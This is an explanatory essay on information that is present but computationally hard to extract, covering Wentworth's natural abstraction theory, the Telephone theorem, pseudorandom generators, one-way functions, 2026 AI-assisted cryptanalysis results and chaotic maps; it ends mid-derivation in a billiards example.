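# Information that exists at a distance but cannot be efficiently extracted: chaos, pseudorandomness and usable information

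## What does it mean for information to exist at a distance?

Information at a distance is information about one part of a system that is still present in parts separated from it by many intermediate variables, in space or time. The temperature of a toaster leaves a trace in the air across the kitchen, and the wording of a lost manuscript leaves a trace in copies from centuries later. The standard measure of such traces comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. People, animals and computer programs all have limited time and memory, so a trace can be present by Shannon's measure and still be of no use to any of them. For example, an eavesdropper who records a long message encrypted with most modern ciphers has enough information to determine its contents but no feasible way to work them out.

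The difference between information that is present and information an observer can extract matters in cryptography, the study of chaotic systems and machine learning. It also matters for a theory of abstraction by John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Wentworth treats everyday concepts such as "tree" or "gear" as summaries of the information that stays relevant far away, and his theory uses only Shannon's measure of information.

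### Entropy, mutual information and chains

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

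I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, for someone who knows Y. The roll of a die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. Someone who learns whether the roll was odd or even still has three faces to choose from, or 1.58 bits, so the mutual information between the roll and its parity is exactly 1 bit. The measure is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

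Distance enters with chains. Three variables form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, when Z depends on X only through Y. Manuscripts form such a chain when each scribe works from the previous copy alone. For any chain of this kind the data processing inequality holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

No computation on Y can raise its mutual information with X. If a program sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate using only the photograph, the sharpened picture cannot contain more information about the plate than the blurred one did. It may well be easier to read, but mutual information does not measure ease of reading.

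In a system with many variables, the middle link is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Given the values in the blanket, the two sides are statistically independent. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a box that someone closes and later opens. The inside can interact with the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the contents when the box is closed and when it is opened.

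A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything relevant to a given prediction. Formally, f(Y) is sufficient for predicting X when P(X|Y) = P(X|f(Y)). For estimating a coin's bias from a hundred tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. A sufficient statistic is minimal when one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, which makes it the coarsest sufficient summary. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017) recall the well-known result that replacing either of two variables by its minimal sufficient statistic about the other preserves their mutual information. In principle, then, one can shrink a very large variable a great deal without making the prediction worse. How far it shrinks depends on how much of it is relevant to the prediction.

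### The gear and the natural abstraction hypothesis

A complete description of a gear in a gearbox would list the position and velocity of every atom, but the gear's rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. In *Anatomy of a Gear*, Wentworth describes the gear as an "information bottleneck" because the motions of its atoms are related to the motions of atoms elsewhere only through a single number, the rotation speed. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth restates this as the claim that, given the overall rotation, the rattling in one chunk of metal is statistically independent of the rattling in a chunk far away.

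Information about the rotation is also available in many places at once. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) explain in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, that one can estimate the gear's speed from any small patch of it, using the average velocity of the atoms there and the patch's distance from the axis. But one cannot reconstruct the velocity of a particular atom from a distant patch.

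Wentworth generalises from cases like this one. According to the slides in Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, abstraction in everyday practice usually means summarising whatever information from some chunk of the world is relevant "far away". The natural abstraction hypothesis adds a claim about the world and a claim about minds. As Wentworth (2021) put it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, for most systems the far-relevant information has far fewer dimensions than the system itself, and a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth splits this into three parts:

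- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold the information relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in ordinary thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of learner arrive at approximately the same summaries.

The first two are empirical. For the third, Wentworth hoped for theorems, with experiments to guide the search for them. If all three hold, an AI system trained on the physical world would form concepts close to human ones, which would make it much easier to understand and instruct.

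In a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *15* (2022), Wentworth gave "far away" a technical meaning. He described the world as a large causal graph and distance as a sequence of Markov blankets, each enclosing the last. Physical influence travels locally, so anything that reaches the outer blankets must pass through all the inner ones. This distance has no unit of length, since one can pack the blankets tightly or loosely and only the limit of many blankets matters. Blankets drawn along different directions can yield different abstractions. If a house beams a television programme through a directional antenna, for example, a cone of air on one side contains the whole episode and the air elsewhere contains none of it. Similarly, there is plenty of information about a gear's rotation throughout the gear, but none reaches a person standing outside a closed gearbox.

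Locality is also part of the reason to expect small summaries. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's reconstruction of the argument, a fact about one place can appear in many distant places only if many layers in between pass it on. Most transmission is noisy because untracked variables interfere at each layer, and over enough layers the noise wipes out most facts. Chaos speeds this up. Any fact that still appears far away must therefore have passed through the layers nearly intact. Wentworth sees the success of science as evidence that the world works like this. Billions of variables could conceivably affect a sled's speed down a slope, from the shape of the sled to the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets a consistent speed.

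The evidence for shared summaries is more indirect. Wentworth's favourite example is that children often learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth roughly estimated that a one-megabyte image allows about 2^(2^1,000,000) possible apple-classifiers, and that learning the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. Children must therefore already have a strong sense of what a word might refer to. Natural abstractions would provide this, but the argument alone does not show that these candidate meanings are summaries of information relevant at a distance, or that a machine would share them. When asked which agents the hypothesis covers, Wentworth said the mathematics did not yet address the question.

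In the comments under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader doubted the convergence claim because languages, cultures and academic disciplines settle on different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. This reader accepted that useful summaries exist, but not that there is a unique natural set of them. Another expected the claim to hold better for "tree" than for "justice", because human notions of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Wentworth conceded that minds will use different natural abstractions according to their needs (a tribe on an equatorial island may never need "snow"), but held that the space of such abstractions is roughly discrete, so two people who both have the concept of snow will not have concepts that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. For the gear, rotation speed and temperature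 would be natural abstractions, while the countless possible mixtures of the two would not.

A commenter in the same discussion considered what happens when even the summary is too large for the agent to reason about. The commenter guessed that values then come in, since an agent that must discard relevant information has to choose what to discard. Wentworth replied with the example of the DNA sequence typical of a kind of tree, which is relevant wherever such trees grow but too long for anyone to hold in mind. People can still refer to the sequence, and reason about what it would predict, without ever computing it. But being able to refer to a summary does not give such an agent the predictions that the full summary would allow.

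### The Telephone theorem

The mathematical core of the early theory is the Telephone theorem, named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words have usually changed beyond recognition by the end, but a listener may still guess the length of the original message, because players pass the length on fairly reliably. Wentworth claims in *The Telephone Theorem* that, in long-range transmission generally, information gets through if nearly every step conserves it nearly perfectly and otherwise disappears.

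Wentworth's post contains an informal argument. Chan, Lang and Jenner state and prove a precise version. Let X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … be any Markov chain whose variables are either discrete or absolutely continuous (roughly, continuous with a probability density). Then there are functions f₁, f₂, … such that:

1. fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞ as t grows;
2. P(X₀|Xₜ) = P(X₀|fₜ(Xₜ)) for every t, so that fₜ(Xₜ) is a sufficient statistic of Xₜ for predicting X₀.

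In the proof, fₜ(Xₜ) is the posterior P(X₀|Xₜ), which is the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to each possible starting value after seeing Xₜ. The second condition then holds because someone who knows this posterior learns nothing more about X₀ from Xₜ itself.

The first condition takes more work. By the data processing inequality, I(X₀;Xₜ) can only fall or stay level as t grows. It can never drop below zero. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach a limit, provided that it was finite to begin with. So for any small number ε there is a point in the chain after which the total remaining loss is below ε. For any later pair of positions t and t+k,

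I(X₀;Xₜ) − I(X₀;Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀;Xₜ|Xₜ₊ₖ) < ε.

The equality follows from the Markov property and the chain rule for mutual information. The middle term is the extra information about the start that someone who already has the later message would gain from the earlier one. Past this point, they would gain almost none.

That makes X₀ and Xₜ almost independent given Xₜ₊ₖ:

P(X₀,Xₜ|Xₜ₊ₖ) ≈ P(X₀|Xₜ₊ₖ) · P(Xₜ|Xₜ₊ₖ).

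The Markov property also allows an exact expansion of the left-hand side:

P(X₀,Xₜ|Xₜ₊ₖ) = P(X₀|Xₜ) · P(Xₜ|Xₜ₊ₖ).

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and dividing by the common factor gives P(X₀|Xₜ) ≈ P(X₀|Xₜ₊ₖ). Far along the chain, an observer who sees Xₜ and one who sees Xₜ₊ₖ therefore hold nearly the same beliefs about where it began. The full proof makes "nearly" precise using standard bounds on the distance between probability distributions, and convergence in probability follows.

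Suppose a message of two independent fair bits passes through a chain of relays. Each relay flips the first bit with probability 10% and copies the second exactly. After t relays, the first bit matches its original value with probability (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2, and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin with that bias. This falls toward zero as t grows, while the second bit still carries 1 bit of information about its original value.

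| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit matches the original | Information in the noisy bit | Information in the whole message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.53 bits | 1.53 bits |
| 2 | 82.0% | 0.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 5 | 66.4% | 0.08 bits | 1.08 bits |
| 10 | 55.4% | 0.008 bits | 1.008 bits |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 bits | 1.0001 bits |

The first relay destroys 0.47 bits and the tenth less than 0.005, because so little is left to destroy. Someone who receives a 1 in the noisy position after ten steps should be 55.4% confident that the original was a 1, and after eleven steps 54.3%. These posteriors agree more and more closely because both are approaching 50%, the probability without a message. For the second bit, the posteriors agree because every observer is certain of the right answer. The limit f∞ therefore amounts to the second bit alone. Even relays with a 1% chance of error eventually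 lose the first bit, with about 0.013 bits left after a hundred steps.

Wentworth describes the information that survives in terms of deterministic constraints, which are quantities that have the same value in one layer and the next, as the second bit does here. If two successive messages contain exactly the same information about the start, some function of the first must equal some function of the second, and that shared value must carry all of that information.

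### What the theorem leaves open

The constraints need to be deterministic only in the limit, which Wentworth calls "the big loophole" and illustrates with string. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of the copies, and so on, with an independent random error of standard deviation σ in every cut. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings. The error in any one string's length has a standard deviation of about 3.2σ, but the standard deviation of the error in their average never exceeds σ, however many rounds follow. The averages of successive generations are never exactly equal, but they get closer as the number of strings grows. Information can therefore persist indefinitely without an exact constraint at any step, if it is spread over enough copies.

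The reliance on a limit also fits poorly with the abstractions people care about. A gear's rotation matters a metre away, but is lost in noise long before the next galaxy. A theorem about infinitely long chains does not cover which information is still available at a metre.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the summary is small. It holds whether a chain destroys everything or copies it perfectly, and with perfect copying the summary is as large as the original. The form of fₜ is unwieldy too, because a posterior over the start lists one probability for each possible starting state, and a start of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ of those. The claim that far-relevant information is low-dimensional is still an empirical one about this universe, as Wentworth first took it to be.

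One commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics "pretty tautological", because the posterior is sufficient by construction and the rest says only that nobody can keep losing information forever. This seems a fair description of the formal content. The more interesting step is the one Wentworth wants to take next, from posteriors to recognisable quantities like pressure, volume or the length of a message, but the commenter saw no general way to find such quantities. The commenter also objected that the theorem fixes one thing to predict, the start of the chain, and moves the observer ever further away, whereas a useful concept has to help predict many different distant things.

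Wentworth's later work partly addresses this. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* replaces the chain with a procedure that repeatedly picks one variable in a system and redraws it at random given all the others. Any information about the original state that survives endless redrawing must have been present in more than one place, as a gear's rotation is, and the definition doesn't require a choice of blankets. Chan, Lang and Jenner sketch why the Telephone summaries should be functions of this redundant information, but caution that they did not formalise the argument. By May 2023, after relying mainly on the Telephone theorem for about a year and a half, Wentworth was proposing another result as a better foundation in *The Lightcone Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023).

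All these versions ignore how much computation an observer needs to get from Xₜ to a belief about X₀, because entropy, mutual information, sufficiency and the posterior P(X₀|Xₜ) depend only on the joint probabilities of the variables. Wentworth knew that such calculations can take a lot of computation. The 2021 project plan describes the brute-force method of computing information at a distance as intractable and makes faster algorithms the first task. But in the plan, this difficulty is an obstacle for researchers who want to measure abstractions and doesn't affect what counts as an abstraction.

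In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth notes that the air between the toaster and the thermometer may encode the temperature as well as blur it, for instance by being systematically cooler, and that an observer can decode the reading by correcting for the difference. That decoding is trivial, but the theorem would also hold if each layer of air applied a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to carry out and infeasible to undo. All the information about the toaster would then reach the thermometer, but no one could feasibly use it to tell whether the toaster was hot.

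## How can encryption leave information present but useless to any fast observer?

A cipher can protect a message by producing ciphertext, the scrambled text an eavesdropper might record, that either contains no information about the message or contains it in a form that takes too long to work out. Shannon treated both cases in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where "theoretical secrecy" holds against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and "practical secrecy" against an enemy with limited amounts of both. He proposed measuring practical secrecy by the average work it takes to find the key from a given length of ciphertext. According to the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015), both this paper and Shannon's 1948 paper that founded information theory grew out of a classified report on cryptography that Shannon wrote in 1945.

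### Perfect secrecy and short keys

A cipher has perfect secrecy if the message M and the ciphertext C are independent, so that I(M;C) = 0. The one-time pad achieves this with a key K, a random string of bits as long as the message, which the sender and receiver share. The sender computes C = M ⊕ K, which flips each bit of M wherever K has a 1. For any message of the right length, exactly one key would have produced the same ciphertext. All keys are equally likely, so seeing the ciphertext doesn't change how likely each of those messages is. The drawback is that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, as *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems* explains, so a two-million-bit file needs two million secret bits that both parties already hold.

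Everyday ciphers make do with keys of 128 or 256 bits, and by Shannon's measure their ciphertexts give away nearly everything. Anyone who has both C and K can read M, so the uncertainty that C leaves about M cannot exceed the entropy of the key:

I(M;C) ≥ H(M) − H(K).

If a file has a million bits of entropy and the key has 256, the ciphertext contains at least 999,744 bits of information about the file. If the file is ordinary language, a long enough ciphertext also removes the last 256 bits of uncertainty, because only one key turns it into readable text. The length needed is called the unicity distance, and it is roughly the entropy of the key divided by the redundancy of each letter. A letter of English carries about 1.5 bits, against 4.7 for a random letter, which leaves 3.2 bits of redundancy. About eighty letters are therefore enough, in principle, to determine a 256-bit key.

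The mathematician John Nash made the same observation in a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, which LibreTexts' *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation* reproduces. Nash wrote that the key is "about determined" once the enemy has about as many bits of ciphertext as the key has, but that the cipher can still be secure in practice if finding the key takes a long enough computation. The letter remained classified until 2012, and by then others had built modern cryptography on the same idea.

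### One-way functions

Cryptographers define "fast" and "hardly ever" precisely in terms of k, the length of the key or input. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k, such as k² or k³. A probability is negligible, written negl(k), if it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other inverse polynomial as k grows.

A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm computes it and no efficient algorithm inverts it on typical inputs. For every efficient algorithm Inv, and for a random k-bit input x,

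Pr[f(Inv(f(x))) = f(x)] < negl(k).

Inv succeeds if it finds any input that f maps to the right output, even if it isn't the original x. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate for a one-way function. A computer can multiply two thousand-digit primes in well under a second, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers recovers them from the product in a feasible amount of time.

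A one-way function can still reveal much of its input. If f is one-way, then so is g(x,y) = (f(x),y), even though g outputs y, half of its input, unchanged. One-wayness also doesn't protect an input drawn from a small set. If the only possible inputs are "hot" and "cold", anyone can apply f to both and see which result matches. Layers of air that apply a one-way permutation would therefore hide a toaster's state only if they mixed it with many random bits and also concealed the bit that distinguishes hot from cold.

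A hard-core bit of a function f is easy to compute from the input x, but no efficient algorithm can guess it from f(x) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that every one-way function yields such a bit. In their construction, r is a random string as long as x, f(x) and r are both public, and the hard-core bit is the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1.

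### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator G stretches a random seed s of k bits into a longer string of n bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition, which goes back to Blum and Micali in 1982. For every efficient test D that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1,

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| < negl(k),

where u is a truly random string of n bits. The left-hand side is the test's distinguishing advantage. It is zero for a test that behaves the same way on both kinds of string and 1 for a test that always tells them apart. The strict version of the definition also gives the test a polynomial amount of helpful advice for each seed length, which covers any trick that someone could build into a program in advance.

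Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to next-bit unpredictability: no efficient predictor that reads the first i bits of the output can guess the next one with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. One direction is simple, because a good predictor makes a good test. For the other, suppose a test has an advantage of ε. Replacing the n bits of a truly random string with the generator's, one by one from the left, changes the probability that the test outputs 1 by ε in total, so at least one replacement changes it by at least ε/n. The strings before and after that replacement differ only in whether one bit is random or comes from the generator, so the test can be turned into a predictor that guesses that bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n. Since n is at most polynomial in k, ε/n is non-negligible if ε is.

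Blum and Micali built a generator from a hard-core bit. It starts with a random seed x₀, repeatedly applies a one-way permutation f, and outputs the hard-core bit of each state. Their f was x ↦ aˣ mod p for a large prime p, and their output bit recorded whether x lay in the lower half of its range. Someone who knows one state can compute all the later bits by applying f, but cannot feasibly guess the bit that came just before. Each bit is thus unpredictable from the ones after it. By Yao's theorem, the string then passes every efficient test. The reversed string does too, so each bit is also unpredictable from the ones before it.

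### One seed in two distant places

Suppose someone stretches a 256-bit seed into two million bits, stores the first million (A) on a disk in Lisbon and the second million (B) on a disk in Osaka, and then erases the seed. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for bulk data, can do the stretching. It uses the seed as its key and encrypts each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on into a 128-bit block, and 15,625 blocks make two million bits.

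There are 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of a million bits. If the outputs are spread anything like randomly, no two seeds will share a first half or a second half. Each half then determines the seed, and the seed determines the other half. So H(A) = H(B) = 256 bits and H(B|A) = 0, which gives

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A) = 256 bits.

This is all the information in B. An observer in Lisbon with unlimited computing power could run the generator on every seed until the first million bits matched A, then read off the contents of the disk in Osaka. But there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, so at a billion billion seeds a second, the search would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

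A faster method would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom generator. Suppose that an efficient predictor reads A and guesses some chosen bit of B correctly with probability 1/2 + δ. One can build a test D from it. Given any string of two million bits, D feeds the first million to the predictor and outputs 1 if the guess agrees with the chosen bit in the second million. On the generator's output, D outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. On a truly random string the two halves are independent, so no predictor can do better or worse than 1/2. The distinguishing advantage is

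|(1/2 + δ) − 1/2| = |δ|,

and D takes barely longer to run than the predictor, so δ must be negligible. The argument makes no assumption about how the predictor works. It might be a formula, a statistical model or a neural network with a trillion parameters, provided that it is efficient.

It does not help the observer to guess something easier, such as the parity of B or whether B has more ones than zeros. If the strings were truly random, A would not help with either guess. If A gave real help on the generator's output, that difference would again serve as a test for telling the output from random strings. The same holds for every efficiently checkable property of B, so a fast observer in Lisbon cannot tell the contents of the disk in Osaka from a million fresh coin tosses.

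The advantage is negligible rather than zero because an observer can always guess the seed by luck. Someone who tries a trillion 256-bit seeds has about a 10⁻⁶⁵ chance of finding the right one. "Negligible" describes how the advantage shrinks as k grows, so the term doesn't strictly apply to a single cipher with a 256-bit key. For such a cipher, cryptographers estimate how large an advantage an attacker could gain in a given number of steps.

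### Missing data and missing computation

Wentworth uses a pair of coins to show how uncertainty about an environment can hide information. Someone flips both coins out of sight and reports only whether they match. The report contains 1 bit about the pair but nothing about either coin alone, and anyone who has the report and later sees one coin knows the other. A one-time pad hides each bit of a message in the same way, with the pad bit as the second coin.

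| The observer has | Information about the target | With unlimited computing power | With one more piece of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report on whether two coins match | 0 bits about either coin | Still nothing | Seeing one coin reveals the other |
| A one-time-pad ciphertext | 0 bits about the message | Still nothing | The pad reveals the message |
| Half A of the generator's output | 256 bits about half B | All of B | The seed reveals B |

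The last column has an odd consequence for the generator: giving the seed to an observer who already has A would add no Shannon information, yet it would cut a search of 10⁵¹ years to a few milliseconds. The seed adds no information because A determines it, so I(B;A,s) = I(B;A) = 256 bits. For the coins and the pad, the missing item does carry information that the observer lacks.

Everyday encryption imitates the one-time pad. A stream cipher computes C = M ⊕ G(s), where the generator's output G(s) replaces the pad, so the two parties need to share only the short seed s. If an eavesdropper could efficiently learn something about the message from this ciphertext that a true pad would hide, the same method would distinguish G(s) from random bits. The ciphertext therefore looks to every fast observer as if it contained no information about the message, though in Shannon's sense it may contain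 nearly all of it.

### Entropy as a fast observer sees it

The two-million-bit string has 256 bits of entropy but behaves as if it had two million. *A Pseudorandom Generator from any One-way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby, 1999) defines a measure of this apparent entropy, called computational entropy. A variable X has computational entropy of at least m bits if there is some variable Y with at least m bits of true entropy that no efficient test can distinguish from X. A pseudorandom generator's n-bit output has computational entropy of at least n bits, because a truly random n-bit string can serve as Y. The time-bounded entropy that Finzi and colleagues use is a related measure.

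"A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function" uses computational entropy to prove that every one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator. The simplest case is a function f that never maps two inputs to the same output. If x and r are random k-bit strings and b is their Goldreich–Levin bit, the string (f(x), r, b) has a true entropy of 2k bits, because f(x) and r together determine b. But b is a hard-core bit, so no efficient test can distinguish it from a random bit, and the string appears to have 2k + 1 bits of entropy. Many independent copies of the string accumulate a large surplus of apparent entropy over true entropy, which lets a hash function extract bits that look uniform and outnumber the random bits that went in. When many inputs share an output, f(x) and r may no longer determine b, and most of the difficulty of the proof is in recovering a surplus in that case.

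In *Computational Analogues of Entropy* (2003), Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson studied which familiar laws of entropy still hold when the observer has limited computing power. They used min-entropy, a stricter measure that depends only on the probability of the most likely value, and compared three definitions of its computational version. The first requires a single high-entropy variable that no efficient test can distinguish from the data, the second allows a different variable for each test, and the third is based on whether an efficient program can compress the data. Whether the three definitions agree depends on the kind of observer.

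They also asked whether a pair of variables always has at least as much computational entropy as either one alone. This is true of ordinary entropy, because adding a variable cannot reduce the total uncertainty. For efficient observers, however, the pair can have less. The output G(s) alone has a computational entropy of two million bits, but the pair (G(s), s) has about 256, because anyone can run the generator on s and check that the result matches.

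### The conjecture underneath

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* says that no one can prove any known practical cipher computationally secure. The one-time pad's security needs no unproven assumption, but every claim above about what a fast observer cannot do with A depends on one.

Wentworth has suggested that pseudorandom generators follow from P ≠ NP, but this implication is not known to be true. P ≠ NP is known only to be necessary. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution. If the two were equal, there would be no one-way functions. To invert f at y, one could test whether some k-bit input beginning with 0 maps to y, which is an NP question, then set the first bit accordingly and repeat for the next. After k tests, the whole input would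 be known.

P ≠ NP may not be enough to guarantee that one-way functions exist. It implies only that every efficient algorithm for certain NP problems fails on some inputs, and these might be so rare that nobody ever meets one. A one-way function has to be hard to invert on nearly all random inputs. Someone must also be able to generate hard problems together with their solutions, for example by choosing x and computing f(x). In 1995 Impagliazzo described hypothetical worlds consistent with everything then known. In "Heuristica", P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average. In "Pessiland", some NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Nobody has since ruled out either world.

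Wentworth's remark requires that one-way functions exist, and no weaker assumption is enough. Håstad and colleagues proved that a pseudorandom generator can be built from any one-way function. Conversely, a generator is itself a one-way function of its seed, because anyone who could recover seeds could also recognise its outputs. Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is. Refuting the assumption would therefore take far more than breaking a particular cipher.

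### How the assumptions stand in late 2026

In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be made true takes time exponential in n. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The new algorithm runs in subexponential time, which can still be far longer than any polynomial, so P may still differ from NP, and the one-way functions that encryption relies on may still exist. But the result limits how hard they can be to invert. Inverting a function computed by a circuit of m logic gates is a satisfiability problem with about m variables, so a function whose circuits grow only in proportion to its input cannot be fully exponentially hard to invert.

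These limits are far from affecting any real computer. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the original paper's parameters, that even the better version of its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

Attacks on lattice problems have been more direct. The best-known form of these problems is learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker sees many random vectors **a**, each with a number b = ⟨**a**,**s**⟩ + e mod q, and has to find the secret vector **s**. Without the small random errors e, the attacker could find **s** by solving linear equations. With them, the numbers b are supposed to look random, like a generator's output. *TAPAS* (2025) describes attacks that train a neural network to predict b from **a**. A network that does better than chance must have learned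 something about the secret, which the attacker can extract with well-chosen queries. In certain settings these attacks match or beat classical ones.

The new US standards ML-KEM (for exchanging keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures) use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save space and time. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an algorithm, found by an internal version of its Claude model, that would let a quantum computer solve some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For lattices of fixed rank, this means n^O(log n) steps, where n is the degree of the algebraic structure. That is slower than any polynomial but far faster than the exponential time cryptographers had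 expected.

A panel of cryptographers assessed the result in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, for which n raised to the power log₂ n is only 2⁶⁴. But the notation omits large constants and a dependence on the rank, and the panel estimated that attacking even the smallest standard keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible. The panel expects improvements, and considers it open whether they will ever threaten keys of practical size. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now.

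Anthropic reported no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no faster attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said that its other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, and that the attack had lowered its long-term confidence in structured ones. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, which ChatGPT wrote, Smart (2026) derived a subexponential attack for ordinary computers from OpenAI's result, but it too becomes useful only at astronomical sizes.

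Some proposed schemes have proved much weaker than expected. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview spent about 60 hours on HAWK, a signature scheme that had withstood two years of expert review. It reduced the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the US standards process, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) reports an AI-driven search that broke eight published constructions. In each case, the attack exploited a flaw in what the designers had built on top of a hard problem, without solving the problem itself.

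AES, the generator in the example with the two disks, has held up better. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a weakened version of AES-128, with 7 of its 10 rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker still needs to have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs encrypted, while the two disks together contain fewer than 2¹⁴ blocks. AES-256 has 14 rounds. Ciphers that have been studied less may be easier to attack. The model reduced an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, from 2⁸⁶ units of work to less than an hour on a desktop computer.

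Older public-key systems are the most exposed to quantum computers. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, would factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time on a large enough quantum computer, which would break RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography and the original Blum–Micali generator. Nobody has built one yet. RSA also had no practical break by other means as of early December 2026, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. But the US National Security Agency had just urged everyone to move to newer systems, and Google and Mozilla had announced that they would stop using the elliptic curve P-256. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi traces the government's warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers.

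The generator in the example uses neither elliptic curves nor lattices. The general quantum method for finding a 256-bit seed is Grover's search algorithm, which would reduce a brute-force search from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸. At a billion billion steps a second, that would still take around ten trillion years.

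## Does chaos hide information in the same way?

Chaos is deterministic motion in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Like a pseudorandom generator, a chaotic system follows simple, exact rules and produces output that looks random. But someone who tries to predict a chaotic system far ahead usually lacks the data, and no amount of computing can make up for that. The observer in Lisbon, by contrast, has enough data to work out the contents of the disk in Osaka but lacks the computing power. Some physical systems are closer to encryption, including random reversible circuits and, if a conjecture from 2013 is right, black holes.

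### The doubling map

The doubling map takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part:

x ↦ 2x mod 1.

In binary, doubling x moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the point. So 0.10110… becomes 0.0110…, then 0.110…. The first digit after the point shows whether x is in the lower or upper half of its range, and each step moves the next digit of the starting number into that position.

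Suppose someone has measured the first 50 binary digits of a random starting number. They know what the leading digit is now and what it will be at each of the next 49 steps. At step 50, a digit they never measured becomes the leading digit, and they can predict it no better than chance. Measuring ten more digits would make the measurement about a thousand times as precise but extend the forecast by only ten steps.

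By Shannon's measure, the 50 measured digits contain 1 bit of information about the leading digit at any step up to the 49th, and 0 bits at any later step. A faster computer would not change this, because the measure already assumes unlimited computing power. Half A of the generator's output, by contrast, contains all 256 bits of information in half B.

An observer who knew all the infinitely many digits of the starting number could predict every step. The state after t steps contains all of those digits except the first t, so the mutual information between the two exact states is infinite for every t. An observer runs out of information about the future only if their measurements have finite precision, as all real measurements do.

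### Billiards and the prediction horizon

Wentworth's example of chaos is a billiard table without friction, on which perfectly elastic balls stand in a line. A player shoots the first ball along the line, but the angle is off by a tiny amount Δθ. If the balls are a distance L apart, the first ball is off by about LΔθ when it reaches the second. It therefore hits the second ball slightly off-centre and sends it away at the wrong angle. For balls of radius R, the new angular error is roughly

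(L/2R) · Δθ.

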